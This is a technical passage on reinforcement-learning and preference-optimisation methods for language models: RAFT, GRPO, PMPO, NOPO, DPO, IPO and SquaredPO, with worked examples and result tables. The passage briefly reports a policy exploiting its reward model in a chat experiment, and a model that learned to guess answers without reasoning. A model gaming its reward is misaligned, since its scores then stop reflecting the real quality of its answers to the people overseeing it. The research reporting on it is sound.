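In the running example, suppose a checker passes B and C and fails A. As in the TRPO example, the policy has one adjustable score per output. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the log-probability of a single sample.

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Raise B, a sampled success | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
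| Lower A, a sampled failure | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Raising B takes probability from C, although C is also correct, whereas lowering A gives probability to both B and C. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for tokens in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Penalising one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which preserves plausible alternatives. But it favours the more probable ones, so lowering A takes B from 3 times as probable as C to 3.7 times.

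With unlimited samples, the two updates would be equivalent. The probabilities of success and failure sum to 1, so maximising the first is the same as minimising the second, and the average gradients are identical. In practice, an update uses only a few samples per prompt. Reinforcing whichever correct answer is sampled makes it more likely to be sampled again and makes the other correct answers less likely.

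Lowering probabilities has its own problem because a log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. The gradient on a success fades as its probability approaches 1, while the gradient on a failure's score stays near full size as its probability approaches 0. With fresh samples, the failure eventually stops appearing, but training on a fixed dataset, or making many passes over one batch, keeps lowering its probability. A failure also doesn't show which outputs should gain the probability it loses. In the example, only B or C can gain it, but a language model can move it to many other bad outputs, such as the very long replies that Gui and colleagues saw when they trained without a supervised loss.

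### RAFT and GRPO on mathematics problems

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on incorrect answers adds when a program checks the final answers. Some of them, including Xiong and Dong, had also developed RAFT. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four answers each, and RAFT kept only the correct answers.

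They also introduced RAFT++, which corrects for taking several gradient steps on one batch. For each token of an accepted answer, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability ratio. This is PPO's clipped objective with an advantage of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Another baseline, Reinforce, is a plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus the same clipping. Iterative DPO generates new preference pairs as training proceeds.

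The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The last column is the LLaMA model's average over the same three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen: Math500 | Qwen: Minerva Math | Qwen: OlympiadBench | Qwen: average | LLaMA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
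| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 | – |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on LLaMA. Correcting for outdated samples made a larger difference than those gaps, adding 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on LLaMA. Clipping was essential to that gain, because a version with the correction but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Reinforce, which penalises every failure at full strength, did worse than RAFT++ on both models and worse than plain RAFT on LLaMA. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

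The two methods differ more clearly in their training curves. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. On both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and KL divergence from the starting model rose faster early on. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of entropy, since a model with less varied answers generates fewer new ways to solve a problem. When they gave RAFT++ DAPO's higher upper clipping limit on LLaMA, entropy stayed higher and the later reward improved. Looser clipping can therefore recover some of the exploration that training on rejected samples would otherwise provide.

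### Prompts on which every answer is wrong

A prompt whose answers are all wrong has no effect in GRPO. Reinforce gives each of those answers a reward of −1 and pushes the model away from all of them, with no correct answer to move it towards. Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. If a model solves a problem 13% of the time, 57% of its groups of four answers will be all wrong.

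Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features to Reinforce separately, using the LLaMA model. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved the training reward more than any other change, and dropping only prompts whose answers were all correct did little. Dropping both kinds made entropy more stable and raised the reward slightly further. This version, which they call Reinforce-Rej, matched GRPO's accuracy with less KL divergence from the starting model. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation brought almost no improvement. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mainly from ignoring prompts with only wrong answers.

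One of the paper's variants doesn't fit this explanation. It subtracts the mean reward, which also sets an all-wrong group's rewards to zero, so it should have improved too. Instead, it increased KL and did not raise the reward. By the paper's formulas, it differs from GRPO only in not dividing by the standard deviation, and that division made little difference in the other test. The experiment is good evidence that all-wrong prompts harm plain Reinforce, but weaker evidence that dropping them explains GRPO's performance.

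### Using failure rates to allocate samples

A method that never trains on failures can still use the failure rate to identify which prompts need more attempts. With the same number of samples for every prompt, RAFT collects many correct answers to easy problems and few or none to hard ones. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GVM-RAFT, which divides a fixed budget of N samples among prompts to reduce noise in the gradient.

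If prompt i has pass rate p_i and receives n_i samples, about n_i p_i answers survive. The variance of the gradient estimate is then at most the sum of G_i²/(p_i n_i), where G_i is the typical size of the gradient from an accepted answer. Minimising this sum for a fixed N gives

$$n_i\ \propto\ \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

With equal gradient sizes, a problem with a 10% pass rate gets three times as many samples as one with a 90% pass rate. If the two share 32 samples, they get 24 and 8, with 2.4 and 7.2 expected correct answers. An even split would give 1.6 and 14.4. The formula alone would waste samples on impossible or mislabelled problems, so Yao and colleagues add a term that reduces the number of samples, n_i, towards zero as the pass rate approaches zero.

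Yao and colleagues estimate the pass rates and gradient sizes from a preliminary set of samples and recompute the allocation every ten steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the allocation raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6% for RAFT++ and from 38.1% to 40.4% for GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 0.1 and 0.8 points. They report that the smaller model trained two to four times faster, but they count only update steps, not the computation used to generate the preliminary samples.

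In these experiments, plain RAFT++ and GRPO also tied at 49.1% on the larger model, while GRPO led by 1.7 points on the smaller one. This confirmation of the earlier result is only partly independent, since Xiong, Yao, Dong and Zhang worked on both papers, and RAFT++ had the higher clipping limit here.

### Preference-based MPO

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extends MPO so that it can lower the probability of bad outputs. The method, preference-based MPO (PMPO), starts from MPO's E-step and M-step and rewrites the target in terms of failure.

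Let s(y) be the probability that output y counts as a success, and F the old policy's overall failure rate on the prompt. The E-step target is the old policy conditioned on success:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,s(y)}{1-F}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,(1-s(y))}{1-F}$$

The M-step maximises the average of log π under q. Let π_rej be the old policy conditioned on failure. Substituting the second form of q gives

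$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\log\pi=\frac{1}{1-F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\log\pi-F\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{rej}}}\log\pi\Big)$$

The first average equals −KL(π_old ‖ π) plus a constant. Dropping the constant and multiplying by (1 − F)/F leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{rej}}}\log\pi-\frac{1}{F}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Training on failures alone can therefore have the same goal as training on successes, as long as the objective includes the KL term. This term follows from the algebra here, whereas MPO's original M-step based its KL limit on a separate assumption.

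PMPO combines both kinds of sample:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{accepted}}\log\pi-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{rejected}}\log\pi-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The weight α balances accepted and rejected samples, and β sets how strongly the new policy is kept close to the old one. The exact KL weight for rejected samples is 1/F, which differs between prompts, but PMPO uses one β for all prompts. The samples don't have to come in pairs, so a prompt can have only accepted samples or only rejected ones.

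The running example shows how β affects training on failures alone (α = 0). If the checker fails A, F is 0.6 and the exact weight is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. At this weight, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same as exact training on successes. At β = 2, the best policy is less extreme, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. At β = 1, the objective has no maximum because its terms in A sum to −0.4 log π(A), which grows without limit as A's probability falls. With only three outputs, the probabilities of B and C would still approach 0.75 and 0.25. In a neural network, training keeps pushing A's probability down, which also disturbs the probabilities of other outputs because they share parameters with A.

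In general, β must be at least (1 − α)/F to keep the objective bounded. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the condition as β > 1 − α, which follows from averaging the negative term over all samples instead of only the rejected ones. For language models, they compute the KL exactly over the vocabulary at each token of a sampled answer. They warn that learning from failures needs a good estimate of the KL.

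### PMPO on control tasks, stacking and chat

On simulated control tasks, the old policy proposed four actions in each state. A learned value function scored them, and the top two became accepted samples and the other two rejected samples. PMPO matched or outperformed MPO on every task tested, including running with a humanoid body, and did well even with rejected samples alone. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 2. Training on rejected samples needed a β above 1, and training on both types generally needed a β above 0.5 for the best results, which fits their condition. β hardly mattered for training on accepted samples alone.

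The stacking experiment used a fixed dataset of 140,000 episodes in which a simulated robot arm stacks coloured blocks using camera images. A value function, trained on all the episodes, labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The KL term trained the policy to imitate the full dataset, including the bad episodes.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
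| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

The increase from 26 to 77 is the most informative comparison, because both runs had the imitation data and differed only in which labels they used. Imitation taught the robot both good and bad behaviour, and training on the rejected actions removed much of the bad behaviour. However, Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The value function could also have labelled all 140,000 episodes, but the table has no run that imitates only the accepted actions from the full set. Such a run would show whether accepted samples are inherently less useful or were too few.

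For chat, Gemma 2B was trained on 500,000 real user prompts over about 4,000 steps. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the top two became accepted samples. Training on both accepted and rejected samples raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. Rejected samples again worked only with a large enough β.

GPT-4 also compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Gemma on held-out prompts. The trained model's training reward rose quickly and it won more often, but its win rate later fell. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the reward model, and the version that used both kinds of sample reached that point soonest. The KL term did not limit total drift because they regularly replaced its reference policy, as they did in all their experiments except stacking.

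The large gain in stacking doesn't contradict the near tie between RAFT++ and GRPO, because the data came from different sources. RAFT++ generates new answers from each updated model, so it keeps finding successes, and it has no imitation term that trains the model to copy mistakes. The robot learned from a fixed dataset with few labelled successes and many bad episodes. Rejected samples are likely to help most when good examples are scarce or the model is also copying bad ones.

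### Successes alone against failures alone

A model can have a high average score even when its answers have lost variety. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss with Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per prompt.

| Training signal | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
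|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and preserved the untrained model's coverage at 256 attempts. Training on successes alone lowered that coverage by 5.7 points on MATH. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there at 256 attempts amount to a few problems. On Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off, training on failures raised MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reaches with reasoning switched on, while training on successes did not improve accuracy. Penalising mistakes seems to have let the model use an ability it already had.

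The fall in Pass@256 is better evidence of lost solutions than an entropy curve. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes successful learning, in which probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, from a shrinking set of distinct correct solutions. In the running example, moving all of A's probability to B and C while keeping their 3:1 ratio lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.56 nats without losing any correct answer. The entropy curves in Xiong and colleagues' paper can't separate the two cases.

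Other experiments show that Zhu and colleagues' result holds only for some models. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on successes alone, on failures alone, and on both with DAPO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on either successes or failures alone helped, but less than training on both, although failures alone matched DAPO when the model had 32 attempts. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, training on either alone made reasoning worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problem when it trained on successes alone. When it trained on failures alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. One would expect this instability when training lowers the probability of some outputs without specifying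 which others should become more likely.

Tang and colleagues got the best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving successes half the weight of failures, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave them one-tenth. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on failures alone works well where the model is already strong, but training on successes alone works better on logic tasks where it is weak. When training penalises an answer, the lost probability moves to the model's other answers, and a weak model has few good ones.

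The effect on entropy is more consistent than the effect on accuracy. *EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern in open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B, where training on successes made entropy drop quickly and answers shorten, while training on failures kept entropy higher and made answers longer. But using failures doesn't reliably prevent entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies also consistently report collapse in GRPO-style training, which uses both successes and failures.

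### Limits that make failure-only training stable

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case where a failing result is more reliable than a passing one. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still have bugs. On TACO, a set of programming problems, 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B answers that passed the public tests were wrong.

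NOPO trains only on failed answers and has two safeguards. The first weakens the update against a failed answer as the answer's probability falls relative to its probability under a reference model. With the loss's temperature set to 1, an answer at a tenth of its reference probability gets 18% of the update it would get at its full reference probability. The second multiplies the update by the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group with no passing answers has no effect, as in GRPO and Reinforce-Rej.

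With Qwen3-4B, NOPO solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts across five code, logic and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 50.7% for Zhu and colleagues' weighted method. Removing the second safeguard made results worse, which supports Xiong and colleagues' finding about all-wrong prompts in a setting where the checker is unreliable.

NOPO would work better than GRPO for someone who can test hundreds of candidate programs, but worse for someone who needs one answer. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, GRPO solved 37.2% on the first attempt, even though it had learned from false successes. NOPO solved 26.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0%, the untrained model 51.1% and GRPO 48.5%.

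## How direct preference objectives compare

RAFT, MPO, TRPO and PPO all learn from scored outputs, which the model usually generates during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from a fixed set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. *BiasGRPO* (2026) calls DPO offline and PPO online because the model generates its own answers in PPO but not in DPO.

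### From the exponential tilt to a loss on pairs

Let π* be the exponential tilt of the reference model for a reward r, so that

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z, which is impractical to compute, cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

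Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π in place of π* and maximised the likelihood of the annotators' choices. If m is the expression inside σ with π in it, the loss and its gradient for one pair are

$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The margin m is the reward difference that the policy's probabilities imply. Training starts at the reference model, where m = 0 and every pair has weight σ(−m) = 1/2. The weight shrinks as the margin grows.

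### When DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning

In theory, minimising this loss gives the same policy as maximising the KL-regularised objective. That requires three conditions:

- The comparisons cover the outputs, so that a chain of pairs links every output the model can produce to every other.
- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward.
- Training reaches the exact minimum, with a network that can represent the tilt and enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities.

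No real dataset meets the first or third condition. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that DPO can reach the optimal policy only with infinite preference data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition: the optimal policy must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The running example, in which outputs A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows why this is doubtful. At β = 2, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.44 and C 0.20, although 88% of people prefer C to A. Yet the reward margin it implies for C over A is 2 × (log(0.20/0.44) − log(0.1/0.6)) ≈ 2, which matches the actual reward difference. DPO and reinforcement learning still agree here, and both keep A ahead because the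 penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the gain in reward.

A falling DPO loss shows only that the model favours the preferred answer more than the reference model did. The model may still produce the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues add constraints to the objective to prevent this.

### What a single comparison leaves open

Suppose the dataset compares only C and A, C wins 88% of the comparisons, and β is 1. The loss is lowest when the margin is 2, which fixes the ratio of C's probability to A's at e²/6 ≈ 1.23 but does not constrain B's probability.

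| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Mean reward | KL from the reference | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Almost all B | 0.010 | 0.978 | 0.012 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

The last two policies fit the data equally well, but the last one is worse than no training by the objective DPO is supposed to optimise. In this example, B is at least a reasonable answer, but in a language model the unconstrained probability could go to any of the many answers that nobody compared. If the data also included a second pair, B against A, with B winning 73% of the time, the tilt would be the only solution.

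The labels cause a separate problem. Annotators usually judge each pair once, so the dataset records that C won but not that 12% of people would have disagreed. If the label is always C, the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, where C is 25 times as probable as A, and keeps falling towards zero as A disappears. With a larger β, the policy moves less to reach a given margin, but at every β the ideal policy for such labels gives A no probability. In the KL-regularised objective, by contrast, β always limits how far the best policy moves.

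### Why preferred answers become less probable

DPO can reduce its loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can't happen in the running example if each output has its own adjustable score, because a DPO step on C and A then raises C's score, lowers A's and leaves B's unchanged. Training that starts from the reference would end exactly at the tilt, but only because B's reward happens to be halfway between the other two.

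Networks share parameters between outputs. Suppose a single parameter controls all three scores, and lowering it by 1 reduces A's score by 2 and C's by 1 but leaves B's unchanged. This might happen if A and C share most of their wording. Training can favour C over A only by lowering the parameter, and the loss reaches its minimum after a change of 2. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.03, 0.92 and 0.04, so C has lost more than half its probability despite being preferred to A.

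*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that training can lower the preferred answer's probability when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. In its training curves, the preferred answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies a second cause. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of others with a similar meaning, and barely affected unrelated ones. With many pairs in the dataset, updates for one pair also changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, and these effects could outweigh the direct effect of a pair's own update.

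The lost probability can shift to harmful responses. Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing training pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations reduced the problem.

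In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the missing coverage. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an altered objective, in which the KL penalty applies only to answers in the dataset and every other answer can gain probability without being penalized. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy under this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. In the running example with B's reward raised to 2, C's probability would fall from 0.1 to 0.037. The theorem shows that this policy has the same DPO loss as the intended one, but not that training will find it.

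### Changing the loss

IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The difference in log-ratios now has a finite target of 1/(2τ), so a label that always favours C no longer drives A to zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes IPO as a generalisation that drops the assumption of a reward for each answer. *BiasGRPO* uses IPO in place of plain DPO because an earlier study found it the most effective variant for reducing bias. But IPO's loss still depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. With τ = 0.25 the target is 2, and in the one-parameter example IPO ends at the same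 policy as DPO, with C at 0.04.

Another way to get a finite target is to train a reward model first and fit the policy's margins to the reward model's scores. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes this method, d-DPO, among its baselines. d-DPO requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid, but it does not require sampling.

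Chi-squared regularisation changes how the loss measures distance from the reference policy. DPO uses log z, where z = π/π_ref, while the version that Huang and colleagues introduced uses z + log z. For this expression to reach 10, an answer must be 22,000 times as probable as under the reference with DPO, but only 7.9 times as probable with the chi-squared version. The chi-squared version therefore strongly discourages large increases in probability, but it has much less effect on decreases because log z dominates when z is small.

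Pipano and colleagues look for a divergence that also resists decreases in probability. Such a divergence sums π_ref f(π/π_ref) over outputs for some function f, and KL uses f(t) = t log t. They show that the DPO derivation works if the slope of f goes to −∞ as t approaches 0, and that the altered objective stops forcing probabilities down if f has its minimum at t = 1 or above. The minimum is at 0.37 for KL and, by the same test, at 0.57 for the chi-squared version. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at 1. Its loss is DPO's with β divided by π/π_ref for each answer, so the effective β is ten times as large for an answer at a tenth of its reference probability.

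The one-parameter example gives a rough idea of the effect, with C again winning 88% of comparisons and β = 1:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared version | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| SquaredPO | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

SquaredPO barely changes C's probability, but this is partly because the update is smaller, since A also loses less. Values of β aren't comparable across divergences. None of the three losses constrains B, which gains most of the lost probability in each case. Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They reported less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark performance.

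Developers can also update the reference during training. Trust-region DPO, from Gorbatovski and colleagues in 2024, either moves the reference's weights gradually towards the policy's or periodically replaces them with the policy's. Each full copy resets the margins to zero and lets the policy move further from a poor starting point. It also removes the fixed anchor, as the repeated tilts of TRPO and MPO do. In the one-parameter example, copying the fitted policy into the reference and fitting the same pair again would lower C from 0.04 to 0.006. Updating the reference therefore makes most sense when the pairs are also new.

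### Fresh pairs and the online–offline gap

Iterative DPO generates answers with the current model, has annotators or a reward model label them, and trains on the new pairs. The new labels show where an earlier update raised the probability of a worse answer. After the one-parameter update, B makes up 92% of the model's samples, so about 8% of new pairs would compare B with C, and C would win 73% of them. The next update would move probability back to C. Guo and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a language model as the annotator, and human judges preferred the results to those of offline DPO.

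Samples can help even without labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes HyPO, which trains on offline pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the current model to estimate the reverse KL from the reference. In the single-pair example, penalizing this KL would distinguish the tilt from the policy that produces almost only B. Among policies with the right ratio of C to A, the one with the lowest KL gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33, close to the tilt. The penalty doesn't measure B's quality, so an untested answer stays near its reference probability.

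Three studies from 2024 shaped the early debate. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tested, including competitive programming. Ivison and colleagues measured a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, while better preference data improved some scores by up to 8. In a direct comparison, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online training clearly outperformed offline training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data fully explained the gap, which persisted with different losses and larger models.

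*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO on a task with a strict output format, using β values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. GRPO's output was 100% valid even at β = 0, while DPO failed at low β. The paper's explanation is that GRPO penalises every malformed output as soon as the model produces one, while DPO supervises only the two answers in each pair. GRPO's reward also checked the format explicitly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online sampling. At β = 0 the DPO loss is constant and has no gradient, so that setting doesn't test DPO.

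### Does on-policy data always help?

Sun and colleagues tested this by training five models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models, or from the model itself (on-policy). One preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. "Own" means on-policy pairs.

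| Model | Before | Public | Own | Public, then public | Public, then own | Own, then public | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

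On-policy data was better for Llama-3 in every comparison and worse for the three weakest models. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from public pairs at first. After one round of training on those pairs, it gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 3.0 from additional public pairs.

Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, because it rarely produces a good answer itself, and that a stronger model needs high-quality examples. They tested this by training Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than those in the public data. In the first round, Llama's answers gave about the same result as Zephyr's own, 13.5%. After a first round on public data, a second round on Llama's answers reached 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more public data and 33.3% for Zephyr's own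 answers. Another model's answers therefore provided more than half of the apparent advantage of on-policy data over public data.

One suggested rule is to compare the model's answers with the existing ones for the same prompts and train on whichever set the preference model favours. The rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, but several of those were decided by less than a point. Its choice also depends on the preference model and the existing data, so it could differ for the same checkpoint with another dataset.

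### Holding the data fixed and changing the loss

To check that the pattern wasn't specific to DPO, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with SLiC-HF, a method that penalises a pair only until the preferred answer leads by a set amount. Each model again did better with the same first-round data as it had under DPO. Switching Zephyr from public pairs to its own lowered its score by 7.1 points with DPO and 2.5 with SLiC-HF, while switching from DPO to SLiC-HF lowered its score by 3.0 points on public pairs and raised it by 1.6 on its own. The data therefore mattered at least as much as the loss in most of these comparisons. An exception was Llama-3 trained on public pairs and then on its own, which scored 12.7% with SLiC-HF and 40.6% with DPO.

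Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh preference pairs, can still perform worse than RAFT and GRPO when a checker can grade answers, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO's loss itself points the wrong way. Reinforcement learning on the KL-regularised objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*). To compare this with DPO, they extend DPO from pairs to K samples from the reference and define two distributions over them:

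$$p_i\ \propto\ \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad q_i\ \propto\ e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

The extended DPO loss minimises KL(q ‖ p). As K grows, its gradient approaches that of the forward KL from the tilt to the policy, KL(π* ‖ π). EXO (efficient exact optimisation) minimises KL(p ‖ q) instead, which approaches the reverse KL and so has the same gradient direction as reinforcement learning.

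If the network can represent the tilt, both directions of KL have the same minimum, so the argument depends on how poorly a real model fits it. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models which generate one token at a time can't represent every tilt, and say that forward KL will then spread probability over mediocre answers between the good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues limit this textbook contrast to model families too simple for their target, and the proof doesn't show that a large language model falls short by enough to matter. A controlled test in which GPT-2 large wrote positive continuations of film reviews offers some support for the argument. Extending DPO to four samples improved its balance of reward against KL, but eight made it worse, while EXO's balance kept improving and began to converge.

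They also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in percent against the supervised model's summaries and against the summaries annotators had preferred.

| Method | Reward model: against supervised | Reward model: against preferred | GPT-4: against supervised | GPT-4: against preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, human pairs | 68.3 | 23.7 | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO, human pairs | 92.5 | 60.1 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
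| DPO, scored samples | 82.7 | 39.8 | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO, scored samples | 97.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| PPO | 93.2 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 | 99.3 | 75.8 | 83.5 | 60.0 |

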